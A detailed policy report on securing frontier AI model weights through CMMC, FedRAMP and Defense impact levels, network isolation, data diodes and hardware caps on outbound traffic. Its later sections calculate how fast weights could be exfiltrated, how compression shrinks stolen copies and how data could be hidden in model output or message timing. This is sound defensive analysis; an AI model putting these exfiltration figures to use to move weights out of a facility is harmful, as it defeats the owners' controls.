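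A companion catalog, SP 800-172, adds requirements meant to resist advanced persistent threats. In May, NIST replaced the 2021 edition with Pillitteri and Ross's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026). Agencies choose requirements based on their missions and risks, and Pillitteri and Ross do not expect any agency to select them all. The law firm Wiley wrote in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026) that the requirements are for CUI associated with a "high value asset" or "critical program", and that the Pentagon had not yet adopted the new revision for CMMC.

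CMMC sorts contractors into three levels.

| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Who assesses | Can the Pentagon require it in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information: non-public information provided or produced under a contract | 15 basic safeguards | The company | Yes |
| 2 (Self) | CUI | The 110 in SP 800-171 | The company | Yes |
| 2 (C3PAO) | CUI | The same 110 | An accredited private assessor | No |
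| 3 | The most sensitive CUI | The 110 plus 24 from SP 800-172 | The Pentagon's own assessment center | No |

The 24 extra requirements at Level 3 come from the 2021 edition. They include isolating systems from one another and running yearly penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. The Pentagon did not select that edition's requirement for dual authorization, which is much like AC-3(2), so even the highest level of CMMC has no general two-person rule for sensitive actions.

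### Where the rollout stands

The Pentagon set up CMMC in 2020 and simplified it in 2024 after companies complained of its complexity, according to *DOD Should Address External Factors That Could Impede Program Implementation* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Phase I began in November 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessments. Phase II would have made outside assessment a condition of many contracts involving CUI from 10 November 2026, and Phase III would have added Level 3 a year later, but the November deadline has been suspended indefinitely, according to Fox Rothschild's *CMMC Level 2 November Deadline Suspended Indefinitely* (2026).

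The July suspension stopped both. Under the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* (2026), program managers may ask only for self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, and contracting officers must remove stricter CMMC requirements from existing contracts. SP 800-171 and the duty to report incidents still apply. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) reports that the department turned the suspension into a binding procurement rule on 3 September, which makes it harder to reverse.

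A task force had until 11 September to review the program, and the Pentagon received more than 1,100 comments. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in place on 18 November, when small contractors testified at a House hearing covered in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The program therefore remains in Phase I at the start of December 2026. The Pentagon can send its own assessors to selected companies, but it can't require a contractor to hire an outside assessor under CMMC.

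MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reported on a survey in which most respondents were still working toward Level 2 certification or had already achieved it. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells CMMC assessments and so has an interest in the result. Whatever the Pentagon decides, a lab, as a private buyer, could still require the company that installs its door locks and cameras to get an outside Level 2 assessment.

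### Working out a score

A Level 2 assessment starts at 110 points and subtracts a value for each requirement the company has not met:

score = 110 − (sum of the values of the unmet requirements)

Each requirement is worth 1, 3 or 5 points, and a company that met none of them would score −203, according to the Department of Defense's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*. The minimum passing score is 88, or 80% of the maximum. A company with at least 88 points but some gaps may receive conditional status, which makes it eligible for contracts but gives it 180 days to close the gaps.

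Suppose a lab meets every requirement except two. It uses MFA only for administrators and people who log in remotely, and it encrypts files with software that has no validation under the federal encryption standard. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets the deduction at 3 points for each of these gaps:

110 − 3 − 3 = 104

The score is well above 88, but the lab still does not qualify for conditional status. A company can generally postpone only requirements worth 1 point, according to the unofficial study site Ancitus. The one exception is encryption that works but lacks validation, which a company may fix later even though it lowers the score by 3 points. MFA has no such exception, so the lab must extend it to every user before the assessment. It can then receive conditional status with 107 points while it replaces the encryption software.

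| MFA | Encryption | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators and remote users only | In use but not validated | 104 | No conditional status, because MFA cannot wait |
| None | None | 100 | No conditional status, because neither can wait |
| All users | In use but not validated | 107 | Conditional status |
| All users | Validated | 110 | Full status |

The point values are a poor guide to the risk of theft. The lab in the example loses 3 points for each gap, but the missing MFA is probably much more dangerous. A thief with a stolen password could log in as an ordinary engineer inside the office network, whereas unvalidated encryption may use the same algorithm as a validated product.

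Controlling where CUI can flow and separating duties among staff are worth only 1 point each. A company could lack both, along with 20 other one-point requirements, and still score 88. That may be tolerable for six months if the company is protecting a supplier's drawings, but for weights it would mean postponing two of the most effective measures against insiders.

### Which of a lab's secrets belong in this tier

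SP 800-171 suits information that would help an attacker but would not by itself give them the model. If someone steals a network diagram, the lab can rearrange the network and change the passwords, but it has no comparable remedy for stolen weights. The following division is a judgment, and a lab could move individual items to a higher or lower level of protection.

| Item | Suitable protection | Reason |
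|---|---|---|
| Routine orders and delivery schedules | Level 1 | They reveal little about the defenses |
| Floor plans, power and cooling drawings | Level 2 with an outside assessor | Builders need copies, and a building is hard to change afterwards |
| Security plans, network diagrams, reports of unfixed flaws | Level 2 plus selected requirements from SP 800-172 | They show an intruder where to start |
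| Weights, checkpoints and their keys | A stricter regime than CMMC | A single copy is enough, and the lab cannot undo the loss |

RAND lists SP 800-171 at SL3, below the levels meant to defend against leading states, which supports keeping weights out of this tier. The incident-reporting rules are also too slow for weights. A contractor has 72 hours after discovering a breach to report it, but a thief with a fast connection can copy a terabyte in minutes.

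The middle tier still matters against a state, because an intelligence service that can't break into the lab may try its suppliers. The best protection is to give suppliers less information worth stealing. Witnesses at the November hearing said that unclear markings lead companies to secure whole packages of data when only a small part needs it, according to MeriTalk. A lab that marked every purchase order as sensitive would create the same confusion, and its contractors would soon stop taking the marking seriously.

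Documents can't always be cut down. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer, told the hearing that nobody can neatly redact an engineering drawing without removing details that the supplier needs. Redacting drawings for an electrician wiring a server room would pose much the same problem. Two other witnesses proposed secure online workspaces where suppliers could use sensitive files without building their own systems to store them. A lab could run such a workspace for its builders, block downloads and close each account when the job ends. Some work would still need printed drawings, which the lab could number and collect afterwards.

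The workspace would also reduce the cost to small suppliers. One witness's five-person company received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate that certification can cost a small firm as much as $593,800. That would be easily affordable for a frontier lab but probably not for a local cooling contractor. If the lab simply demanded certification, it might lose the best contractor or get a false assurance from a desperate one.

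### Overstated scores and the False Claims Act

A company that assesses itself has a reason to score itself generously, because a high score helps win contracts, an honest low score may lose them, and the Pentagon checks only some companies. The company enters its score in a Pentagon database, and a senior official affirms each year that it still complies. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) confirms that both duties continue during the pause.

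The False Claims Act gives companies a reason to report their security honestly. Anyone who submits a false claim for federal money, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, is liable for three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A company that sends invoices while hiding its failure to meet the contract's security terms can be liable even if nobody has stolen anything. The Act also lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, so an engineer who knows that a score is false has a reason to come forward.

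Two settlements this year show the False Claims Act in use. Logzone paid about $500,000 to resolve allegations over a nearly perfect self-assessment score that a Pentagon audit had found highly inaccurate, according to Washington Technology. In November, ILC Dover and a sister company settled for $13 million. The government alleged that they lacked required security plans for long periods, submitted inaccurate assessments and stored defense information with a cloud provider they had not properly checked, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The allegations did not identify a particular breach.

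The Act is much weaker as a protection for weights. It covers only claims for government money, so it would not apply to a lab that adopts SP 800-171 voluntarily and then exaggerates its compliance to customers, though other laws might. It also works slowly. The conduct alleged against ILC began in 2018, eight years before the settlement. A $13 million payment is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and it would not recover stolen weights. A lab that borrows the CMMC requirements should therefore also pay for an outside assessment, even while the Pentagon does not require one.

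### The AI security framework in the defense act

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 would build AI security requirements into this system. It orders a framework "to mitigate risks to the Department of Defense from the use of such technologies", as quoted in Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security*. Theft of a model the Pentagon relies on would plausibly be such a risk. It is less clear that the framework would protect a lab's newest model if the Pentagon hasn't bought it, even if that model is far more capable.

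Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements, and encouraged it to work with companies and academics, according to AGORA. A separate provision, section 1512, requires a policy for the AI that the Pentagon itself uses. The policy must address dangers such as poisoned training data, unauthorized access and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions), as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains.

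Section 1513 has had little visible effect so far on the rules that contractors follow. Crowell & Moring described the framework in January 2026 as still to be developed, and the Pentagon's July instructions for CMMC contain no requirements specific to AI. The pause also weakens the means of enforcement that Congress chose, because if the Pentagon added AI requirements to CMMC now, it would have to rely on suppliers' own assessments and the few it carries out itself.

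Freshfields expects AI suppliers to respond as companies did to earlier cybersecurity clauses, which some accepted without doing the work to comply, while those that invested early gained a competitive edge. But investing early in CMMC would not by itself protect a lab's weights against a state. The framework would have to add measures that no CMMC level requires, such as two-person approval for exporting weights and a hardware cap on outgoing traffic.

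## Authorizing cloud infrastructure under FedRAMP High and the Defense Department impact levels

CMMC applies to computers that a contractor runs for its own use. Frontier labs also rent machines from cloud companies, and federal agencies often use the labs' models through those clouds. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services for the whole government, and the Defense Department adds its own requirements through impact levels (ILs). A lab that sells a model at FedRAMP High or IL6 has met a much stricter standard than CMMC. But these standards are designed to protect the customer's data, and they cover the weights only where the weights are on the same system as that data.

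### What an authorization adds to a list of controls

If a lab only adopts a catalog of controls, outsiders have to trust its claim that the controls work. To get an authorization, the lab must first define a boundary around the equipment, software and staff that the controls apply to. In its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which approves clouds for the Pentagon, explains what the boundary includes. If a company rents out basic computing, the boundary includes its networks, storage, machines and the software that divides each machine among customers. If it sells a finished application, the boundary also includes the application, and the customer is responsible only for matters such as its own user accounts.

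Cloud services often run on other cloud services. A lab that runs a chatbot in another company's government cloud can inherit that cloud's controls instead of proving them again. The chatbot still needs its own authorization, because it has to meet many of the same requirements itself. The lab also inherits the cloud's weaknesses, and the chatbot may lose its authorization if the cloud loses its own.

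An accredited outside company then tests the controls and writes a report. The provider hires this assessor, so the assessor has a reason to keep the provider happy.

A named official has to accept whatever risk remains. At the Pentagon this takes two decisions. First, DISA's official grants a provisional authorization, which means the service is secure enough for a certain level of information. Then the official responsible for the military system that will use the service signs an authorization to operate, which accepts the risk for that use. FedRAMP now calls its own approval a "certification" because people so often confused it with an authorization to operate, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

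After approval, providers scan for vulnerabilities every month and undergo a new assessment every year. DISA can revoke a provider's authorization if it doesn't meet the requirements.

### Steps, time and cost

For a commercial cloud service at IL4 or above, the usual process is as follows:

1. A part of the Defense Department agrees to sponsor the service.
2. The provider draws the boundary and writes a security plan.
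3. An accredited assessor tests the controls for the highest level the provider wants. Approval at that level brings the lower levels with it.
4. DISA reviews the results and decides on a provisional authorization.
5. The customer's official decides whether to sign an authorization to operate.
6. The provider begins its monthly scans and yearly assessments.

FedRAMP's average authorization time fell from more than 12 months in fiscal year 2024 to about five weeks in 2025, according to GovWhitePapers, even though the program lost 50 employees and about half its budget. The five weeks very probably cover only FedRAMP's own review, because a provider needs months to prepare for and complete an assessment. If customers will rely on a cloud's own service for managing encryption keys, the National Security Agency has to evaluate that service, which takes at least three months.

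Authorization costs vary too much for an average to be useful. In a review GAO published in 2024, providers and agencies gave estimates ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Even the top of that range is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the delay and the limits on staff are likely to matter more to a lab than the expense.

### What FedRAMP High contains

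FedRAMP High adds 40 controls and enhancements to NIST's High baseline, for a total of 410. One of the additions is SC-7(10), which requires providers to prevent data exfiltration. FedRAMP also sets many of the values that NIST leaves open, so a provider has less room to technically comply by choosing weak ones.

FedRAMP High still does not require dual authorization (AC-3(2)) or hardware-enforced separation (SC-49). One engineer acting alone could therefore export a model, although the exfiltration tests would make it more likely that the provider had already found and closed the route. FedRAMP's baselines also do not address classified information, so the Pentagon needs additional requirements.

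### The four impact levels

The Defense Department uses impact levels 2, 4, 5 and 6; it merged levels 1 and 3 into the others. The table follows the January 2025 edition of DISA's guide. "US persons" means citizens, nationals and permanent residents.

| Level | Data allowed | Separation from other customers | Provider's staff | Network connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and non-public information of low sensitivity, but no CUI | Nothing beyond FedRAMP Moderate | Any nationality | Internet |
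| IL4 | CUI | Strong separation by software; commercial customers may use the same machines | US persons | The Pentagon's unclassified network, NIPRNet; other customers may connect privately or over the internet |
| IL5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems | Separate hardware from customers outside the federal government | US persons | As for IL4 |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Dedicated infrastructure in a facility approved for classified work | US citizens with background investigations | The Pentagon's Secret network, SIPRNet, or another approved circuit |

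DISA has since revised the guide several times, and it had already marked the IL5 separation rules as under review. Release 7 was out by August 2026 and calls for more information from providers about their staff and how they get access, according to *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a blog post by the compliance company InfusionPoints.

The move from IL5 to IL6 improves protection for weights the most. An IL5 service can connect indirectly to the internet, whereas an IL6 service is a closed environment that includes the systems its administrators use. A remote attacker would have to find a way past that isolation or recruit an insider. However, IL6 only covers information up to Secret, and SL5 calls for Top Secret protection. The intelligence agencies keep Top Secret information in separate clouds under their own rules.

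### How IL6 builds on FedRAMP High

Each layer of IL6 does a different job:

- FedRAMP High supplies the general controls and the outside assessment.
- CNSSI 1253, the procedure for military and intelligence systems, adds controls for systems rated high on confidentiality and high on integrity. It leaves availability open, so customers who need the service to stay up must write that into their contracts.
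- The classified information overlay adds controls for systems that hold classified data.
- The Pentagon's own additions, known as FedRAMP+, bring in further controls and stricter values. Most of those for IL5 also apply at IL6, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*.

The assessment company Schellman counted 618 controls in the IL6 baseline under an earlier edition of the Pentagon's guide, about 50 percent more than in FedRAMP High.

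Background checks are one example of how the layers change a control. For PS-3, the control on screening staff, FedRAMP leaves the type of investigation to the customer. At IL6, everyone with access to the system must be a US citizen with at least a Tier 3 investigation, the kind required for a Secret clearance. People whose misconduct could do government-wide harm need the deeper Tier 5 investigation. At least five of the provider's staff also need one so that they can attend meetings with the government.

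According to DISA, a provider needs a classified contract before the government will clear its facility, and a cleared facility before it can receive IL6 authorization. A lab without such a contract can copy the technical controls but cannot obtain the clearances or the authorization.

### What the authorization proves about the weights

Several AI services have received these approvals. In April 2025, Microsoft announced that agencies could use OpenAI's models through its cloud at every classification level, including IL6. Amazon announced the same year that some of Anthropic's Claude models were approved at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 in its government cloud. Three AI providers that FedRAMP had prioritized completed Low authorizations in January 2026, according to *FedRAMP 20x Implementation*, an unsigned online guide. A Low authorization is very weak evidence of protection against attacks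 by a state.

An IL6 authorization gives a Pentagon customer good reason to expect that Secret documents entered into a model will stay inside a closed environment. It gives much less assurance that the model itself is protected, because the lab also sells it to the public and keeps copies for research. DISA expects an IL6 service to run on an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial infrastructure. The following table applies this distinction to a typical commercial model.

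| Copy of the model | Inside the IL6 boundary? | Who checks its protection |
|---|---|---|
| The copy that serves Secret users | Yes | The assessor, DISA and the customer's official |
| A version trained further on Secret documents | Yes | The same people |
| Copies in the public service | No | The lab and its commercial cloud provider |
| Checkpoints in the training cluster | No | The lab |
| Copies that researchers use | No | The lab |

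A thief would ignore the first two rows and target whichever of the others was easiest to reach. Only the version trained on Secret documents has no copy outside the boundary, but a thief could still get most of its abilities by stealing the commercial model it came from.

The protection inside the boundary is also incomplete. DISA's rules on ownership and encryption cover the data the department's users enter or create. Wherever possible, the customer alone controls the encryption keys for that data, so the cloud company's staff cannot read it. This would not work for the weights of a commercial model, because the provider has to decrypt them to run the service. The weights do benefit from the closed network, the approved building and the vetted staff.

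DoD's guide to AI systems says that the infrastructure needs an authorization to operate but the model does not. The model's developers supply evidence for the infrastructure's authorization file, such as the model's source, its training background and the results of security scans. This evidence helps an official judge whether the model would endanger the system, but is much less useful for judging whether someone could steal the model. The guide does treat weights as sensitive when a system is retired, and lists them among the things to destroy.

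A lab that wants an authorization-style review of its weights should therefore draw the boundary around every copy. It can hire an accredited assessor and use the FedRAMP High or IL6 controls, but the result would be a private audit, because the government programs assess services that agencies buy. The lab should also check which security controls it inherits from its cloud provider. If it rents machines in the provider's ordinary commercial region, an IL6 authorization for a separate set of data centers doesn't cover them. Customers can test a lab's claims by asking it to list every place that holds the weights and identify which are inside the boundary.

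### Approving changes quickly enough

Under DISA's rules, a provider must give the Pentagon 30 days' notice of any significant change, meaning one likely to affect the system's security. An assessor retests the system after the change. If the provider makes an unapproved change that affects risk, DISA can revoke the authorization. A team that made significant changes one at a time and waited 30 days for each could make only 12 a year, while a frontier lab may change its software many times a day.

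Most of those daily changes would not count as significant. DoD says that adding a model to an authorized system typically does not need a new authorization, though the responsible official can require one. The waits would mainly affect infrastructure changes, such as a new kind of chip, another data center or a new way for researchers to connect.

A lab could borrow this distinction. Code that passes automated tests could go live the same day, while any change that opened a new route out of a weight enclave, added a storage location or gave another group access would wait for a security review. DoD has a similar approach called continuous authorization, which lets a system keep its approval as long as its owners meet requirements that include active cyber defense and constant monitoring. In July 2025, DoD was still working out the criteria for AI systems.

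FedRAMP's 20x program, announced in March 2025, replaces much of the paperwork with automated evidence that controls are working. Providers are largely expected to define and justify their own security methods, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. FedScoop reports that they must also update their certification files automatically as their systems change. In its instructions for the first pilot, FedRAMP told providers to plan for continuous checks and notices of significant changes.

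In its pilots, FedRAMP initially authorized 12 of 26 submissions at the Low level and 8 of 14 at Moderate, according to its *Timeline*. The new route opened to all providers at those levels on 31 August 2026. The rules also rename Low, Moderate and High as Classes B, C and D, and add a Class A for providers working toward a higher class.

Automated evidence suits some of the controls that matter for weights. Software can confirm every hour that thousands of machines are encrypting their storage and blocking unapproved traffic, whereas a yearly assessment may check only a sample. But letting providers choose their own methods makes the assessment depend more on the assessor's judgment, and FedRAMP acknowledged that assessors in the second pilot were unsure how deeply and widely to test.

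The reform also does not yet cover Class D, the level that matters most here. A Class D pilot was still to come when FedRAMP published the rules in June, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). Applications under the older system, Rev5, end on 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*, while existing certifications last until at least the end of 2028. If Class D is not open by the time Rev5 applications end, new services will have no ordinary route to FedRAMP High, on which IL5 and IL6 depend.

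### The stolen signing key

In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials in Microsoft's cloud, which had a FedRAMP authorization. They had obtained a signing key, which is used to create the digital tokens that a service accepts as proof that a user has logged in. Anyone who holds such a key can forge a login without a password.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated the theft, reported in 2024 that the hackers had entered the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The key belonged to Microsoft's consumer service and should not have worked for government accounts, but Microsoft's software accepted it because of a flaw. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021 after an outage. The company could not determine how the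 hackers had obtained the key. The State Department discovered the intrusion itself, using detailed logs that cost extra.

Reviewers of the government service had missed both the old key and the flaw that made it dangerous. An assessor who looked only at how government users logged in would probably have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from a consumer system the government did not use. A lab could lose its weights in a similar way. It might isolate the machines that store them, but an attacker could still get in through a company-wide login system that can create administrator accounts on those machines. Any system that can grant access to the weights therefore belongs inside the authorization boundary, even if it never holds a copy.

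### The digital escorts

In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. US staff with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", supervised the engineers' work. ProPublica found that Microsoft had developed the arrangement to satisfy Pentagon officials who were worried about its foreign employees. But the escorts often lacked the technical skill to judge what the engineers were doing, so they could have mistaken a harmful command for routine maintenance.

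Here the problem was in the paperwork that assessors and officials relied on. A Microsoft security plan obtained by ProPublica did not mention the company's operations in China or foreign engineers. The think tank FDD (2025) argued that the plan's vague description of escorts may also have misled the outside organizations responsible for screening. Microsoft said it had told the government about the arrangement, but Pentagon officials failed to notice it despite years of reviews under three administrations. ProPublica did not establish that the engineers had stolen anything.

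Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work after the reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access the department's systems. The revised rules are less strict. They allow "personnel from non-adversarial countries", but require escorts to be technically qualified in the systems concerned and call for detailed logs that identify the escort, according to ProPublica. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 goes further on countries of concern, including China and Russia. It bars their citizens from any access to the department's clouds, even under an American's supervision, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*.

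A lab has the same problem whenever a chip maker's engineer or a cloud company's support team needs to fix a machine that holds weights. An escort who doesn't understand the commands offers little protection. The lab should have someone who understands the system approve each command before it runs. Its assessor should compare the security plan with the access logs, including who connected and from which country.

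## Separating networks and limiting what can leave them

Checking who connects to a system is easier when it has few connections. The government keeps its classified networks separate from the internet and from one another, and lets data pass between them only at controlled points. A lab can copy most of this. Because model weights are large, a lab can also slow their theft by capping how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. This is difficult because the model's legitimate output has to leave the same way.

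### How the government separates classified networks

An air gap is the absence of any cable or radio link between a network and less trusted ones. Someone has to carry data across it, for example on a disk. The gap blocks most remote attacks, but the disk can bring an attack in. In 2008 malicious software on a flash drive infected classified US military networks, as the Pentagon acknowledged two years later.

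Small amounts of data can also cross an air gap unnoticed, for instance through radio signals from equipment. A lab can tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second for weights because they are so large, but not for encryption keys, which are small. At 5 kilobits per second, leaking a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*. Tolerating leaks of this size could make an air gap much cheaper to build.

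A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. A common design is an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other and no hardware that could send anything back. If the diode points into a secret network, staff can bring in software updates without creating a path for data to leave. The sender never gets an acknowledgment, so it has to include extra data that lets the receiver repair errors. SP 800-53 covers such links in AC-4(7), which the High baseline leaves out. An inward diode works well for delivering training data to a cluster, but it would block a model's outputs from reaching users outside.

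Data that leaves a classified network electronically usually passes through a cross-domain guard, which inspects transfers between networks of different sensitivity. The guard takes each message apart, checks the contents against strict rules and builds a new message for the other side. It may hold doubtful items for a person to review. Ordinary commercial products generally lack these capabilities, according to NIST commentary reproduced in Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 overlay.

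Guards work best on data with a rigid format, such as a list of map coordinates. A model's output is mostly free text and code, and an intruder who controlled the model's servers could hide pieces of the weights in harmless-looking sentences. Format rules would not catch all of this, so a lab also needs to limit how much text leaves the network.

A thief could also hide data in the timing of messages or in the headers that direct them through a network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway device that removes both kinds of signal from a data center's traffic. The device is meant for auditors checking what a data center has been running, but a lab could use the same kind of device alongside a guard.

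### Choosing encryptors for links between sites

A classified network that covers several sites has to send traffic over lines that outsiders might tap, so an encryptor at each end makes the traffic unreadable in between. The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies devices called Type 1 encryptors for this purpose. Government agencies can get them, but a lab generally needs a government contract to do so.

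The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified program offers an alternative. It lets agencies protect classified data with two independent layers of commercial encryption, so that an attacker who breaks one must still break the other. The SL5 overlay applies this "Rule of Two" by requiring at least two encryptors from different makers, in series, on every link between sites. Each must be validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for encryption modules. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that Type 1 devices may be preferable if the government is willing to help.

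Two layers of encryption are much stronger than one only if they are unlikely to fail together. Products from different makers may contain the same chip or encryption software, so the lab should check what is inside each one. It should also have different administrators manage the two sets of keys. Even then, the encryptors protect only against someone listening on the line, not against an intruder inside the network, whose traffic they would encrypt and deliver like any other.

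The overlay also requires hardened, alarmed conduit for cables that carry enclave traffic out of the secured area, even if the traffic is encrypted. The usual SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

### Weight enclaves inside an isolated network

The overlay puts weight enclaves inside a larger network called the SL5 Network. This larger network has no connection to external networks, but it may span several cities and include remote offices. Systems for training models, running them and studying their internals belong in the enclaves, where only signed code can run. Less dangerous models stay in the larger network, outside the enclaves.

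Although Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped, each one keeps a narrow electronic connection to the larger network so that code can enter and answers can leave. The cap on outgoing traffic applies to that connection.

An enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. If a transfer is too big for the outbound limit, staff must move it on encrypted physical media. This is manageable for a finished model, because one drive can hold the weights and the lab needs to move them only occasionally. But the drive is easy to steal, so it needs protection throughout the journey.

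Incoming data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it for poisoned training data and other attacks on AI models, and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detectors are not good enough to stop sophisticated attackers. An attack hidden in training data could therefore get into an enclave, which is another reason to control what can leave.

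The SL5 Network has no publicly accessible parts, so a lab can't use it to sell a model over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own research and whose best models are worth more inside the company than as products. If the lab also sold the same model to the public, the copies used for that would be outside the enclaves.

### Setting the outbound limit

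The time needed to steal the weights over a network is their size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. Transferring 1 TB takes 93 days at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) but only about 22 hours at 100 Mbit/s.

The limit on outgoing data has to be in hardware that the enclave's computers can't reconfigure, because an intruder who controlled those computers could turn off a software limit. A hardware limit works even if nobody notices the intruder. The limit also has to cover every way out, including the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines.

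The lab then has to leave enough capacity for legitimate output. Suppose that 30,000 AI agents run inside the enclave, each producing 50 tokens a second, and that each token takes 32 bits:

30,000 × 50 × 32 = 48,000,000 bits per second, or 48 Mbit/s

With the cap at 48 Mbit/s, a thief who took over the whole connection could remove 1 TB in about two days. Staff would probably notice, because none of the agents' work would get out. A thief who used only a tenth of the capacity would be harder to detect but would need about 19 days.

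A thief may not have to move the full 1 TB. Companies often store weights in smaller number formats to run models more cheaply, and a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes (GB). *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that thieves could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller, though the full tests covered only small open models. A 16-fold reduction from 16 bits leaves 1 bit per parameter, or 125 GB for a trillion parameters. Sending that out at 48 Mbit/s would take less than six hours.

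To choose a cap, the lab can work backwards from how long it wants a theft to take:

maximum speed = size of the smallest useful copy in bits ÷ required delay in seconds

To make stealing a 125 GB copy of the weights take a year, a lab would have to limit outgoing traffic to about 32 kilobits per second, which is 1/1,500 of the rate the agents in the example need. A lab confident of detecting an intruder within a month could allow about 12 times as much traffic, but it would again be relying on its detection system.

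A lab could limit the total volume of data leaving a data center as well as the speed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 GB ever leaves, nobody can steal more than 10 GB over the network. But the agents in the example would use up 10 GB in under half an hour, so the lab would have to keep renewing the allowance.

Neither limit does much to protect secrets that fit in small files. At 1 Mbit/s, 100 megabytes of research code could leave the network in about 13 minutes. The lab still needs guards, monitoring and tight access rules to protect its training methods.

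### Making the legitimate output smaller

The lab can lower the cap if it can send less data. The example uses 32 bits per token, but 17 are enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of about 100,000. Text is also predictable, so it can be compressed much further. Rinberg and colleagues used a small open model to predict each token of a text, then encoded likely tokens in fewer bits than unlikely ones. This reduced chatbot conversations to 18% of their size at 17 bits per token, and to about 10% when they used versions of the small model adapted to particular topics.

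Compression improved further when a strong model rewrote its solutions to competition math problems as briefly as possible. Choosing the most compressible of ten rewrites reduced the text to 3.4% of its original size.

The table applies these results to the 30,000 agents. It assumes that their output compresses as well as the test texts and that the lab sets the cap at exactly the speed the agents need.

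| What leaves the enclave | Speed needed | Time to steal 1 TB | Time to steal a 125 GB copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, at 32 bits | 48 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 5.8 hours |
| Every token, at 17 bits | 26 Mbit/s | 3.6 days | 11 hours |
| Every token, compressed to 10% | 2.6 Mbit/s | 36 days | 4.5 days |
| Brief rewrites, compressed to 3.4% | 0.87 Mbit/s | 107 days | 13 days |
| One token in 20, compressed to 10% | 0.13 Mbit/s | 2 years | 91 days |

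Compression on this scale is hard to run reliably. The computers on both sides of the boundary must run the same small model and get exactly the same numbers from it, and a tiny difference between chips can make the rest of a message unreadable. Brief rewrites may also leave out explanations the reader needs.

The last row of the table depends on processing the output inside the enclave, which can reduce the amount of data leaving it by more than compression can. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results, or sending out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a weaker model in the larger network carries out. The lab can also move systems that need a lot of model output into the enclave, so that this output never leaves it.

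Meeting the cap of 32 kilobits per second would mean releasing only about one token in 80, even with text compressed to 10% of its original size. That may be feasible for research agents that spend most of their tokens on reasoning. It would not work for a writing or coding service, where customers pay for the text itself.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested an extreme version in which a strong model sends out only yes-or-no answers. A weaker model attempted each problem, sent the strong model ten questions about its work and then revised its answer, so the strong model sent out only ten bits per problem. On problems that the strong model could solve and the weaker one had failed, the weaker model corrected 23% to 72% of its answers on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

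These results make the method look more useful than it probably is. The strong model had the correct answers when it replied, which it would not have in real work. The weaker model also did nearly as well on several tests when it answered its own questions. On grade-school math problems, it corrected 19% of its mistakes alone and 23% with the strong model's help. Much of the improvement therefore came from the weaker model rechecking its own work, which does not require a frontier model.

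### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centers makes separation easier by limiting the facility to running trained models. The hardware and software can then leave out every feature that inference does not need. One-way diodes and formally verified protocols control how the isolated parts of the system exchange data.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. A proof can cover every message a component might receive, while testing can cover only some of them. But a proof doesn't rule out mistakes in the specification or show that the factory built the component as designed. Simple components are much easier to verify, which is a strong reason to leave out unnecessary features.

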